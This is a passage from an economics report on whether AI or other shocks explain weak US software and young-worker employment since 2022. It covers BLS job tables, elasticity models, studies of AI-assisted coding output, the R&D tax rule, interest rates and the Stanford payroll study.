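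The evidence on jobs, as opposed to funding rounds, comes from Britain. In *Cloud Computing and Firm Growth*, DeStefano, Kneller and Timmis used data on 8,251 firms from 2008, 2013 and 2015. Firms that expect to grow may be more likely to sign up for cloud services, so simply comparing users with non-users could mislead. The researchers therefore used an instrument, meaning something that affects employment only by changing whether firms adopt the technology. Their instrument was fibre broadband, which reached some telephone exchanges years before others and ran faster at firms close to the exchange.

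Adopting the cloud raised employment, sales and output per worker at firms that were ten years old or younger in 2008. Older firms did not grow, and they closed some sites. ITIF (2019), a technology think tank in Washington, summarised an early draft of the study, in which employment at young adopters grew 13 per cent more a year than at similar firms still waiting for fast enough broadband.

Fast broadband might also help young firms in other ways, such as by making it easier to sell online, which would make the cloud's effect look larger than it was. DeStefano and colleagues checked whether their instrument also predicted the use of other technologies, but no such check can cover everything. The firms they studied also came from almost every industry, so many of the new jobs will have been for salespeople or warehouse staff. The study is therefore better evidence that cheap computing creates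 jobs at young firms than that it creates programming jobs.

### Software employment before, during and after the pandemic

Many programmers in the United States work for computer systems design firms, which write and run software for other businesses, or for software publishers, which sell their own products. The figures below come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment for Professional, Scientific, and Technical Services* and *Employment for Information*. They are yearly averages, so the 2022 figure almost entirely covers the months before ChatGPT's release that November.

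| | Computer systems design | Software publishers |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs in 2010 | 1,610,000 | 261,000 |
| Jobs in 2019 | 2,358,000 | 466,000 |
| Jobs in 2022 | 2,618,000 | 641,000 |
| Jobs in 2025 | 2,579,000 | about 655,000 |
| Growth a year, 2010–2019 | 4.3 per cent | 6.7 per cent |
| Growth a year, 2019–2022 | 3.6 per cent | 11.2 per cent |
| Growth a year, 2022–2025 | −0.5 per cent | 0.7 per cent |

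Software publishers added 175,000 jobs in the three years to 2022, almost as many as in the previous nine years. Growth then nearly stopped in both software publishing and computer systems design, just as interest rates rose and ChatGPT appeared. The decline has continued in computer systems design, where employment fell by 1.2 per cent between July 2025 and July 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' monthly payroll count, *All Employees, Computer Systems Design and Related Services*, which excludes the self-employed.

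These figures cover everyone in the industry, including salespeople and managers. Crane and Soto estimate that about 45 per cent of people in computer systems design are coders, but they found a similar break when they counted coders alone.

A hiring binge during the pandemic would explain the stall at software publishers fairly well. If their employment had kept growing at its pre-pandemic rate from 2019, it would have reached about 686,000 in 2025, only 5 per cent above the actual figure. A binge explains less in computer systems design, where employment was already slightly below its old trend in 2022 and was about 15 per cent below it by 2025. The industry's old growth rate of 4.3 per cent a year could not have lasted for ever, but its firms did not simply hire too early and then wait for demand to catch up.

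Low interest rates do not explain the whole boom either. The Federal Reserve raised its rate from almost zero to nearly 2.5 per cent between late 2015 and the end of 2018. Yet employment growth at software publishers rose from 5.1 per cent a year between 2010 and 2015 to 8.6 per cent a year between 2015 and 2019. In computer systems design, growth slowed from 4.9 to 3.6 per cent a year. Rates were still low by historical standards, so this is a weak test, but something besides borrowing costs must have kept demand for software growing.

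### When higher productivity creates jobs

Once AI makes developers more productive, employers could want more of them or fewer. That depends on the price elasticity of demand for software, which is the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by one per cent.

A short derivation shows how high the elasticity must be to protect jobs. It simplifies a model in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (Bessen, 2019) by assuming a constant elasticity. Let L be the number of developers, A the output of each one, e the elasticity, and D the demand for software from all other causes, including the state of the economy.

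1. Developers together produce A × L.
2. If competition forces firms to pass on their savings, the price of a piece of software equals the pay that goes into it. With the wage as the unit of money, the price is 1/A.
3. At that price, customers buy D × A^e.
4. Production equals purchases, so A × L = D × A^e.

Dividing both sides by A gives the employment rule:

L = D × A^(e−1)

Higher productivity raises employment if e is above 1 and lowers it if e is below 1. Suppose AI raises each developer's output by 30 per cent, so the price of software falls by 23 per cent, and nothing else changes.

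| Elasticity | Software sold | Developers employed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | up 17 per cent | down 10 per cent |
| 1 | up 30 per cent | no change |
| 1.5 | up 48 per cent | up 14 per cent |

In the first row, D would have to rise by about 11 per cent to bring employment back to where it started. That could happen in a boom. Computer systems design grew by 4.3 per cent a year in the 2010s, fast enough to make up a 10 per cent loss in about two and a half years. Anyone who looked only at the number of jobs might then conclude that AI had had no effect. If a recession cut D by 10 per cent instead, employment would fall by about 19 per cent, and they could just as easily blame AI for the whole fall.

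The rule assumes that firms pass the whole saving on to customers, so it overstates job growth if they don't. If firms kept half the saving as profit, the price would fall by 11.5 per cent instead of 23. Even with an elasticity of 1.5, employment would then fall by about 7.5 per cent instead of rising by 14. Developers' jobs therefore depend partly on whether competition makes software firms pass on their savings.

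### How demand runs out

Elasticity changes as a product gets cheaper. Bessen studied three American industries over more than a century and found that demand responded strongly to price at first and hardly at all by the end.

| Industry | Early elasticity | Late elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

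When cloth was expensive, many people could afford only one set of clothes, so they bought much more as the price fell. Later they bought spare clothes, and then curtains. Once they had all the cloth they could use, further price cuts increased sales very little. During the nineteenth century, output per worker in American cotton mills rose nearly thirtyfold, but consumption rose a hundredfold, so the mills needed more workers. In the late twentieth century, productivity kept rising, but most of the jobs disappeared. The broadwoven textile industry employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011, though foreign competition caused some of that loss.

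Bessen calls these estimates very rough, and the model leaves out business cycles and new products, but it fits the long rise and fall of employment in all three industries. It also suggests that faster progress need not destroy more jobs, despite the common belief that it must. While demand is elastic, faster progress creates jobs faster, though it also means customers have enough sooner.

None of this shows where software is on that path today. Many small businesses still use spreadsheets and paper forms because custom software costs too much, which suggests plenty of unmet demand. A phone owner with eighty apps, however, is more like a family with enough curtains. Crane and Soto think demand for code is likely to respond more in the long run than in the short run, since businesses need time to develop new products. The elasticity that matters to someone graduating next summer may therefore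 be well below the one that matters over a whole career.

Demand also stops protecting workers if a machine takes over the entire job, but that has been rare. Of 271 occupations in the 1950 US census, Bessen found only one, elevator operator, that had disappeared by 2010 largely because of automation. However, Bessen was writing before AI could do much programming, and expected most AI to take over only some of the tasks in each job for the next ten or twenty years.

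### Cloud computing and AI lower different costs

Suppose developers' pay and computing each make up half the cost of a software product. If the price of computing halves, the product becomes 25 per cent cheaper. With an elasticity of 0.6, sales rise by 19 per cent. Each unit still takes as much developer time as before, so developer employment also rises by 19 per cent.

Now suppose AI instead halves the time developers need. The product again becomes 25 per cent cheaper and sales again rise by 19 per cent, but each unit needs half as much work, so employment falls by 41 per cent. Sales would have to double to keep every developer in work, which would require an elasticity of about 2.4.

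The employment rule's dividing line, an elasticity of 1, holds only if developers' pay is the whole cost of software. When their pay is a smaller share of the cost, a rise in their productivity lowers the price less, so customers must respond more strongly to the lower price to keep developer jobs from falling. Cheaper computing, by contrast, creates work for developers at any elasticity above zero.

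The difference between cloud computing and AI is smaller than this example suggests. Cloud computing also eliminated some technical jobs, because firms that rented servers needed fewer people to look after their own. Like the cloud, AI can make a start-up's first attempt cheaper. Once start-ups no longer had to buy servers, salaries were presumably their largest early expense, and AI reduces the number of people they have to pay.

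For that reason, a rise in start-ups may create fewer jobs this time. After 2006, first funding rounds in the cloud sectors were about 20 per cent smaller, but the number of firms receiving them grew about 45 per cent more than in the comparison sectors. The total raised in these rounds was therefore roughly 16 per cent higher than it would otherwise have been, and less of it was spent on machines.

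*AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) cites two studies that found 10 to 20 per cent more new firms in the industries where AI helps most. If there were 20 per cent more start-ups but each needed 30 per cent fewer developers, start-ups would hire 16 per cent fewer developers overall. One of the studies, by Bena, Bian and Giannetti, found that new firms were smaller but that employment in these industries grew, even in the occupations most exposed to AI. Some new firms may be starting small and growing quickly, or existing firms may be hiring. Either would be a more hopeful sign for developers than the number of start-ups, especially when so much AI investment goes into data centres instead of software teams.

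### Whether more code becomes more software

Applying the employment rule requires a figure for A, and two 2026 studies showed how much that figure depends on what one counts. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier, when the tools were less widespread.

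Developers who used all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, made 180 per cent more commits (saved batches of changes). They worked on 50 per cent more projects but produced only 30 per cent more releases, the finished versions that users can install. Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to stages that still depend on people, such as reviewing code and deciding what to release. If those stages don't speed up along with coding, unfinished work accumulates before them.

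Under the employment rule, with an elasticity of 0.6, a 180 per cent gain reduces employment by 34 per cent and a 30 per cent gain reduces it by 10 per cent. With an elasticity of 1.5, the same gains raise employment by 67 and 14 per cent. Releases are the better measure because customers buy finished software. Human bottlenecks therefore make AI's effect on employment smaller in either direction, at least until AI can do the reviewing too.

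*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software firm. In June 2025 the firm's technology chief told staff to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by the number of pull requests (proposed changes that colleagues review before adding them to the product). Staff hit the target in the tenth month, by which time the company was labelling about 90 per cent of pull requests as written by AI.

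He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of coworkers whose AI use had not changed. Output rose by about 12 per cent at first and kept growing with use, to roughly one and a half times its earlier level. That is less than a doubling, so other causes may explain some of the overall increase. The extra pull requests were larger than before, and extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain, so staff did not reach the target merely by splitting up their work or working more days.

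Code review became the bottleneck. Each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests and increasingly approved them without comment. Automated tools soon reviewed more pull requests than people did. Still, the share of changes the firm later had to undo did not rise. Output grew much more in newer parts of the company's code than in old ones, where AI made little difference. Programmers who maintain old systems may therefore be safer for now than those who build new ones.

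The company set no limit on spending on AI tools, so the gain is probably larger than it would be at a typical firm. The study did not measure whether the company sold more software or needed fewer developers, which we would need to know to apply the employment rule.

Demirer and colleagues came closer to measuring demand by looking at how much people used new apps. Since mid-2025, the number of new apps has risen sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store and modestly on Google Play, but has changed little on SourceForge, a site for free software. Total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase on any of the four, and more new apps failed to attract even a modest audience.

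For consumer apps, this looks like the saturated demand in Bessen's later figures, but it is not a direct estimate of elasticity. Many apps are already free, so making them cheaper to produce does not lower the price, and users have limited time for more of them. Some of the new apps may also be poor or hard to find. Most importantly, the data exclude software that businesses buy or write for themselves, where unmet demand seems most likely and many developers work.

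### Why job losses can come before new jobs

Even if AI eventually creates as many jobs as it destroys, the losses may come first. In Esposito and Zhang's example, an established software company uses AI to answer support requests. It already has customers and a queue of requests, so it can cut staff time as soon as the system works. A founder who uses AI to write a new product still has to find customers, make the product reliable and arrange to sell it, and may do all of this alone for months before hiring anyone.

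Esposito and Zhang built a model of the whole economy around this difference in timing. They assume that AI becomes 50 per cent more efficient and that the effort needed to start a new project falls by a quarter. Existing firms can use AI to save labour at once, but take years to expand their sales. If the efficiency gain comes suddenly, paid hours fall by 4.6 per cent straight away and take about three years to recover. If it spreads over seven years, which they think is closer to actual adoption, hours fall by only 0.23 per cent and recover after almost seven years.

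The size of the dip depends heavily on the assumption that existing firms expand slowly. When they can expand at once, even a sudden gain cuts hours by only 0.07 per cent. The long-run result depends on what people do with higher incomes. If they choose substantially more leisure, hours are still about half a per cent below their old path after fifteen years, although people consume more. The model also treats all workers alike. A small dip for the whole economy could still include heavy losses in one occupation, and people who lose their jobs in year one may not be the ones hired in year six.

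Employment records up to early 2026 don't show whether the model is right. Esposito and Zhang found that industries more exposed to AI had neither lost significantly more jobs at existing workplaces nor gained significantly more at new ones. Their slow-adoption case predicts this, but so does the theory that AI has had no effect on employment. But they think the data rule out a sudden gain of the size they modelled.

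The history of cloud computing gives some support to the idea that jobs can arrive long after the technology. Employment at software publishers grew by less than 6 per cent between 2006, when Amazon launched its cloud service, and 2010. The financial crisis was partly responsible, but anyone judging cloud computing by its first four years would have missed nearly all the jobs that followed. ChatGPT had been available for four years in November 2026. Weak employment so far is therefore poor evidence against a later AI boom, but it doesn't make one more likely.

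In the computing era, new firms eventually accounted for a large share of American jobs. By 1998, firms that had first hired staff in 1978 or later had 42 per cent of all payroll jobs. That figure includes every kind of business, from software to restaurants, so it shows how much employment new firms can build up over twenty years, but not how much of it computers created.

### Students who enrol in a boom and graduate in a slump

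A boom also increases competition for jobs later, because it draws more students into computing. They graduate about four years later, when the market may have weakened.

This happened after the technology bust of 2001. Employment in computer systems design fell by 12 per cent between 2001 and 2003, but the number of computing degrees kept rising. American universities awarded about 59,000 computing bachelor's degrees in 2004, according to the National Center for Education Statistics, largely to people who had enrolled near the top of the boom. The number had fallen to about 38,000 by 2009, so relatively few new graduates were available when the cloud-era boom began.

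By 2023 the number had reached about 113,000, nearly three times its 2010 level, while employment in the two software industries had risen by about 75 per cent. New graduates depend more on how fast the number of jobs is growing than on the total, because experienced staff already hold most of the existing jobs. The two industries added about 222,000 jobs between 2021 and 2022, but lost about 40,000 between 2023 and 2024. Students who enrolled in 2020 were studying when employment was growing and graduated when it was shrinking.

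A larger graduating class can raise unemployment among graduates even if employers hire as many as before. If employers hire 80,000 new computing graduates a year and the class grows from 90,000 to 113,000, the number left without such a job rises from 10,000 to 33,000, even if AI has no effect. Estimates of AI's effect based on the unemployment rate of young programmers therefore need to account for class size.

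Enrolment in US computing programmes has begun to fall. Undergraduate enrolment dropped by more than 12 per cent in autumn 2026, according to National Student Clearinghouse figures reported by Business Standard in *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (2026). Over two years, enrolment has fallen by 18 per cent in undergraduate programmes and 27 per cent in graduate programmes.

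Most of the students who did enrol in 2026 will graduate around 2030. If demand for software has recovered by then, they could be as well placed as the small classes that graduated around 2010. If AI has taken over most of the work employers used to give beginners, being in a small class will help them much less. Either way, the employment figures for 2030 will include fewer young programmers, partly because fewer people trained as programmers.

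## The economic shocks that hit AI-exposed jobs from 2022 onwards

Before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, American software employers had three reasons to hire fewer people. Interest rates were rising, the pandemic surge in online business was over, and a new tax rule had made software more expensive to develop. Tariffs, lower immigration and higher fuel prices followed in 2025 and 2026.

Crane and Soto point out that simply comparing programmers' employment before and after ChatGPT assumes that nothing else changed around 2022. They call this a strong assumption, especially because coding jobs are fairly concentrated in certain industries. About a third of American coders work in computer systems design, so anything that hurts that industry affects many of them, even if AI has no effect on their jobs.

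### Higher interest rates

The Federal Reserve raised its interest rate by more than five percentage points between March 2022 and the summer of 2023, according to Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026). The longer a firm has to wait for its income, the more a rise in rates hurts it. A rise from 1 to 5 per cent cuts the present value of money due in one year by 4 per cent, and of money due in ten years by 32 per cent.

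The rise in interest rates barely affects a payroll bureau whose clients pay every month, but it makes a start-up that expects its profits in ten years worth about a third less to investors. Many start-ups pay their developers with venture capital, and Quartz, a business news site, reports that this funding dried up as rates soared. Higher rates also hurt builders, because most people borrow to buy a home, so the shock reached many jobs that AI can barely do.

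Hiring can fall much further than employment. Suppose a software firm with 100 staff adds 10 posts a year and loses 15 people to resignations, so it hires 25. When interest rates rise, it stops growing. Its staff see fewer openings elsewhere, so only 10 resign. The firm now hires 10 people a year, 60 per cent fewer than before, although it still employs 100 and has laid nobody off. Iscenko and Millet (2026), two economists at Google, argue that this kind of slowdown leaves young workers "stranded at the bottom of the ladder".

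The rate rise reached every employer at once, so the hiring it prevented is hard to estimate without an unaffected group for comparison. *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (2026), a post on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, confirms that overall hiring has slowed since ChatGPT's release, but most of the rate rise came in the eight months before that release, so higher rates could also be the cause. During the boom of the 2010s, software publishers grew faster while rates rose between 2015 and 2018, but that rate rise was half as large and took twice as long, so the comparison doesn't help much.

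Interest rates stayed high after the Federal Reserve stopped raising them in July 2023. Its rate was still close to 4 per cent in autumn 2026, compared with almost zero at the start of 2022. Weak hiring in 2024 or 2025 could therefore still be due to interest rates. However, a rate that stays high makes a certain number of projects unprofitable, and once firms have cancelled those, hiring should settle at a lower level. If hiring keeps falling in some occupations but not in others, interest rates become a less convincing explanation.

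### The end of the pandemic hiring surge

During the lockdowns of 2020 and 2021, people moved much of their shopping, work and entertainment online, and many technology firms hired as if the change would last. Meta, which owns Facebook, roughly doubled its staff between the end of 2019 and the autumn of 2022. On 9 November 2022, three weeks before ChatGPT's release, it announced that it would cut 11,000 jobs. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said he had wrongly expected the surge in online business to be permanent.

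A firm that has hired too early can correct this by not adding staff until it needs more. At their 2010s growth rate, software publishers would not have needed their 2022 workforce until 2024, so this correction alone would explain a pause in job growth of about two years. Computer systems design firms had not hired ahead of their earlier trend, so they had much less to correct.

Crane and Soto's estimates only partly fit the explanation that the slump in coding jobs was a correction in hiring, after which growth should have returned to its old rate. In industries where more than a tenth of workers are coders, the number of coders grew by about 6 per cent a year before ChatGPT and not at all afterwards. When Crane and Soto left out 2022 and 2023, growth after ChatGPT came to about 2 per cent a year. The slump was therefore worst in those two years, when firms were correcting their hiring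 and interest rates were rising, but growth then resumed at only about a third of its earlier pace.

Many coders work in other industries, such as banking, where they are a smaller part of the workforce. In those industries, growth in coder employment slowed from 3.9 to 1.9 per cent a year. Leaving out 2022 and 2023 made the slowdown larger, though the estimate is imprecise. A correction at technology firms can't easily explain this. Something more lasting seems to have slowed the hiring of coders across the economy. It could be AI, high interest rates or both.

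The correction also does not fit the timing for young workers very well. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, used payroll records covering millions of people to compare jobs with high and low AI exposure. The two groups had already diverged around the pandemic, but by November 2022 the more exposed jobs were back to roughly their pre-pandemic position relative to the less exposed ones. The decline since then has taken them below that position.

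That weakens the case for a correction but does not rule it out. Someone hired at 24 in 2021 was 29 by 2026, and may still hold a job that would otherwise have gone to a new graduate. The surplus workers would then be counted in an older age group, making employment among experienced staff look healthy.

### The tax rule for research costs

From 1954 until the end of 2021, American firms could deduct the whole cost of research and development (R&D) from their taxable income in the year they spent the money. A 2017 tax law ended this from 2022, and the new rule also covered software development. Firms had to spread the deduction for domestic research over five years. Because the first year counted as half a year, they could deduct 10 per cent in that year, 20 per cent in each of the next four and the last 10 per cent in the sixth.

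*The Consequences of Limiting the Tax Deductibility of R&D* (Cowx, Lester and Nessa, 2025) explains that Congress included the rule mainly to offset the cost of the law's tax cuts. Many firms expected Congress to repeal the rule before it took effect, so some made no plans for it.

The rule could create a tax bill for a firm that made no profit. Suppose a software company has sales of $1 million a year and spends all of it on developers. It would have paid no tax under the old rule. The table shows what it would have owed under the new one, at the 21 per cent corporate tax rate.

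| Year | Deduction | Taxable profit | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100,000 | $900,000 | $189,000 |
| 2 | $300,000 | $700,000 | $147,000 |
| 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $105,000 |
| 4 | $700,000 | $300,000 | $63,000 |
| 5 | $900,000 | $100,000 | $21,000 |
| 6 | $1,000,000 | $0 | $0 |

The company pays $525,000 over five years and does not get it back as long as it keeps spending at the same rate. Hiring another developer on $150,000 adds a further $28,350 to the first year's tax bill, compared with the old rule.

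For a firm with plenty of cash, the rule mattered much less, because it only delayed most of the deduction. Cowx and her colleagues calculate that $304 million of research spending used to save a firm $63.8 million in tax immediately. Under the new rule, the savings were worth $53.0 million in present value, a difference of less than 4 per cent of the spending.

#### Evidence on research spending and jobs

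Cowx and her colleagues measured the effect by comparing firms whose financial years end in different months. The rule already applied to the 2022 accounts of firms whose year ended in December, but not to those of firms whose year ended in September, October or November. Both groups faced nearly the same economic conditions, so interest rates should have affected them similarly.

The December firms paid about 10 percentage points more of their profits in tax, and their research spending fell by 4.5 per cent relative to the comparison group. Among the most research-intensive firms, it fell by 11.6 per cent, or $18.0 billion in total. Firms that were short of money cut research, while those with easy access to money largely kept it going and cut share buybacks and equipment spending instead.

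When the researchers included only December firms that had reported an effect from the rule in their accounts, they got the same average cut, but it was no longer statistically significant, possibly because the sample was smaller. The comparison firms knew the rule would reach them within a year. If they began cutting early, the study understates the effect.

Cowx's *Bad breaks* reports that firms also cut the number of people working on R&D. In Marketplace's *Federal tax incentives could mean more tech research and innovation* (2025), Lester cautiously linked the cuts to technology jobs, saying they could have contributed to the industry's slowdown.

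At least half of research spending goes on pay. As a rough estimate, if half of the $18.0 billion was pay, at $200,000 a person, it would have covered about 45,000 jobs, many of them in drugs and electronics. By 2025, computer systems design had about 450,000 fewer jobs than if its old trend had continued. Even if all 45,000 jobs had been in that industry, they would explain only a tenth of the gap.

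EY (2019), an accountancy firm working for a business coalition, had forecast a smaller loss that would stay at 23,400 research jobs throughout the first five years.

The true loss could be larger. Cowx and her colleagues studied only listed companies, and they also give a figure of $41.6 billion for all the December firms in their sample, which would imply about 104,000 jobs. But that figure may be too high, because they applied the average percentage cut to the average firm's assets. A few giants raise that average, and large firms with plenty of cash are the least likely to have cut research.

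Research on the 2017 tax law gives a wider reason for caution about scaling up such results. The Congressional Research Service's *Economic Effects of the Tax Cuts and Jobs Act* (2025) reviewed studies that used similar comparisons to estimate the law's effects on investment, and found that some implied increases too large to fit the national figures.

The effect on small private firms is harder to judge. Pecoraro, Hoffman and colleagues (2026) found in *Estimating the Present Value of R&D Tax Benefits in the United States* that between 2012 and 2016 the average firm gained 36 cents in tax benefits from each dollar of research, but young, small, loss-making firms gained only 23 cents. A start-up with large losses had little tax to save, so it had less to lose from the new rule. The firms most at risk were probably those close to breaking even, like the one in the table.

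#### Whether the rule caused the technology layoffs

Quartz blames the rule for several of the best-known technology layoffs, including Microsoft's 10,000 job cuts in January 2023 and Meta's cuts during what it called its "Year of Efficiency". In a note added later to *The Pulse* (2024), from The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for software engineers, the writer doubts this and thinks the end of near-zero interest rates is a more likely cause.

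The evidence suggests that the rule does little to explain the cuts at Microsoft and Meta. Both had easy access to money, and Cowx and her colleagues found that such firms mostly protected their research. The rule better explains cuts at small, marginally profitable software firms, which rarely make headlines. It doesn't explain weak hiring in customer service well, because little of that work counts as research, although its AI exposure is also high.

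Congress restored the immediate deduction for domestic research in July 2025. It applies to tax years beginning after 31 December 2024, according to Baker McKenzie's *Demystifying Sections 174 and 174A* (2025). Firms must still deduct the cost of research abroad over 15 years, according to the Tax Foundation, a Washington think tank. An American company now gets a larger immediate tax saving from employing a developer in Ohio than from employing one on the same salary in Poland.

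If the tax rule had been a main cause of the weakness in software jobs, hiring should have begun to recover after its reversal. Instead, employment in computer systems design kept falling in the year to July 2026. Firms may need longer than a year to respond, and other pressures may have cancelled out the benefit, but the continued fall makes it hard to argue that the rule was a main cause.

### Tariffs, immigration and fuel prices

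There is less evidence on the shocks of 2025 and 2026. Tariffs raise the cost of imported materials, and frequent tariff changes make it hard for firms to plan. An employer unsure about next year's costs may postpone hiring, because waiting costs less than hiring someone and then laying them off. The direct costs of tariffs fall mainly on firms that make or sell goods, but uncertainty can also delay hiring in their offices and at their suppliers.

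Lower immigration reduces the number of people available for work rather than the number employers want to hire. It can therefore slow job growth without raising unemployment, which is largely why the breakeven rate has fallen so much.

Fuel prices affect software firms mostly through interest rates. In *Russell's Teapot*, a polemic against what he considers an AI bubble, Storm (2026) blames tariffs and the war in Iran for higher energy costs and higher interest rates. The mechanism is nonetheless standard. Higher fuel prices raise inflation, and central banks respond by raising rates. US inflation was near 4 per cent in late 2026, and the Federal Reserve had raised its rate in September. Anyone who counts fuel prices and interest rates as separate causes of weak software hiring is therefore likely to count some of the damage twice.

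Workers have also become more cautious about quitting. Carbonaro cites figures from the job sites Indeed and Glassdoor suggesting that about 349,000 fewer people quit each month than their dissatisfaction with their careers would predict. If employers would have refilled all those posts, this reduces monthly hiring by about 6 per cent. Attributing that loss to AI would be wrong unless people are staying because they fear AI.

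Some of these shocks may make AI's effect look smaller than it is. Researchers use factory and construction jobs for comparison because they have low AI exposure, but tariffs and lower immigration probably reduce these jobs more than office jobs. If AI cut exposed jobs by 5 per cent and tariffs cut the comparison jobs by 3 per cent, a researcher who ignored the tariffs would find a gap of only 2 points and underestimate AI's effect by more than half.

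### How leaving out a shock distorts the estimate

A formula gives the size of this kind of error. If a researcher compares jobs with high and low AI exposure but leaves out their sensitivity to interest rates,

measured effect = true effect + g × d

Here g is the effect of one extra point of rate sensitivity on employment over the period, and d is how many more points AI-exposed jobs have on average than other jobs. Rising rates therefore change employment in exposed jobs by g × d relative to other jobs, and the researcher mistakes that change for part of AI's effect.

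Suppose the measured effect is −16 per cent and g is −20. Subtracting g × d gives the true effect.

| Link with AI exposure (d) | Effect of interest rates (g × d) | True effect of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | −16 | 0 |
| 0.4 | −8 | −8 |
| 0 | 0 | −16 |
| −0.1 | +2 | −18 |

If d is 0.4, interest rates caused half of the measured fall. If d is −0.1, the exposed jobs were slightly less sensitive to rates than the comparison jobs, so ignoring rates made AI's effect look smaller than it was. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues did report a 16 per cent decline for young workers in an earlier version of their study, but the values of g and d here are invented.

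To overturn an estimate of AI's effect by pointing to higher interest rates, a critic must therefore show that they destroyed more jobs in exposed occupations than in others. *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found a slightly negative link across occupations between AI exposure and sensitivity to interest rates, though for workers of all ages combined.

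Every omitted shock adds its own g × d to the measured effect. The tax rule and the pandemic correction were concentrated in software, where AI exposure is high, so leaving them out exaggerates AI's effect. Leaving out tariffs and lower immigration probably understates it. These errors may partly cancel out, so a study that ignores all the shocks could be nearly right by luck. Correcting for only one shock could then make the estimate worse.

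### When AI and a recession make each other worse

The formula assumes that AI would cut jobs by the same amount whatever the state of the economy. That assumption is wrong if firms wait for a slump before they automate, and measuring every shock perfectly would not correct the error. For example, AI alone might cut jobs by 2 per cent and a recession alone by 5 per cent, while the two together cut them by 12 per cent.

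| Change in jobs | No recession | Recession |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 0 | −5 per cent |
| With AI | −2 per cent | −12 per cent |

The separate effects add up to only 7 per cent. The other 5 per cent are jobs that employers cut only because they had both a reason to save money and AI that could do the work. Counting AI first attributes 2 per cent to AI and 10 per cent to the recession, while counting the recession first attributes 7 per cent to AI and 5 per cent to the recession.

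Both figures for AI are correct, but they measure different things. The 2 per cent is the share of jobs that would be lost to AI in a healthy economy. The 7 per cent is the share of all jobs that were lost in the recession but would have survived without AI. Likewise, 10 per cent of jobs would have survived without the recession. A politician who blames AI for the loss of 7 per cent of jobs and a union that blames the central bank for the loss of 10 per cent can therefore both be right, even though only 12 per cent of jobs have gone.

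One could split the extra 5 per cent equally, which attributes 4.5 per cent to AI and 7.5 per cent to the recession. These shares add up to the total, but they are little use for prediction, because removing AI would not save 4.5 per cent of jobs in either a recession or a healthy economy.

The combined job loss from AI and a recession may also be smaller than the sum of the separate losses if both threaten the same jobs, because an employer can cut each job only once. A credit squeeze that delays AI projects would have a similar effect.

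In the example, comparing exposed jobs with similar jobs that AI can't do would give an effect of 2 per cent in a healthy economy and 7 per cent in a recession, even though the method and the AI are the same. If the extra damage grew in proportion to the downturn, a recession half as deep would give 4.5 per cent. Estimates from 2022 to 2026 come from a period of high interest rates and few layoffs. If AI and recessions make each other worse, those estimates are probably too low for a deep recession and too high for a boom.

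## The dispute over young workers: AI or interest rates

Since late 2022, employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 has fallen in the occupations most exposed to AI and grown in less exposed ones. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University first reported this in August 2025, and think AI may be partly responsible. Two economists at Google replied that higher interest rates were the more plausible cause. Both sides agree that these jobs have become harder for young people to get. The cause matters to anyone choosing a career, because hiring should recover as interest rates fall if high rates caused the decline, but probably won't if AI now does the work.

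### What the payroll records show

The Stanford study uses records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for American firms with over 26 million employees. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used monthly data on between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees at the same set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. They used the GPT-4 ratings to divide occupations into five groups by AI exposure, then compared how employment changed at each age.

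Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 per cent in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. If the exposed groups had grown at the same rate as the others, they would have had about 110 young workers in June 2026 for every 100 in November 2022. They had about 89, which is 19 per cent fewer.

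Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Employment across all ages grew by about 4 per cent in the most exposed fifth of occupations, compared with 6 per cent in the whole sample. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, so even a steep fall in their employment hardly changes the total.

The study's best-known figure, a 16 per cent decline, comes from a version published in late 2025. The first version reported 13 per cent. Both figures come from a regression that adjusted for changes at each firm, whereas the 19 per cent is a plain comparison, so it is not directly comparable with them. On the plain comparison, the shortfall grew from 15 per cent in July 2025 to 19 per cent eleven months later.

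This gap opened because employers hired fewer young people. After 2022, young workers became less likely to leave or lose their jobs, and that likelihood fell at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in barely exposed ones.

Some of the study's other results are easier to explain by AI than by interest rates. Anthropic's data on Claude use distinguish between people who hand a whole task to the model and people who use it for help with their own work. Young workers' employment fell in occupations where people mostly handed tasks over, but showed no such pattern where they mostly used Claude for help. The fall was also steepest in the states where people use Claude most. Interest rates don't obviously explain either result, though these occupations and states may differ from others in ways unrelated to AI.

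ADP supplied the data and also funds the Stanford lab that produced the study, including for an unrelated project. ADP could review the paper only to prevent the release of confidential information.

### Education, earlier trends and national surveys

The August 2026 version adds several reasons for caution. The table covers workers aged 22 to 25 at firms that have been in the data since 2018. It shows the gap in employment growth between the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI and the fifth least exposed, after Brynjolfsson and colleagues allowed for other differences between the occupations.

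| Differences allowed for | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | −17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
| Remote work | −15.2 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 |
| All three | −8.0 |

The last estimate is so imprecise that the true gap could be anything from a 19-point shortfall to a 3-point advantage.

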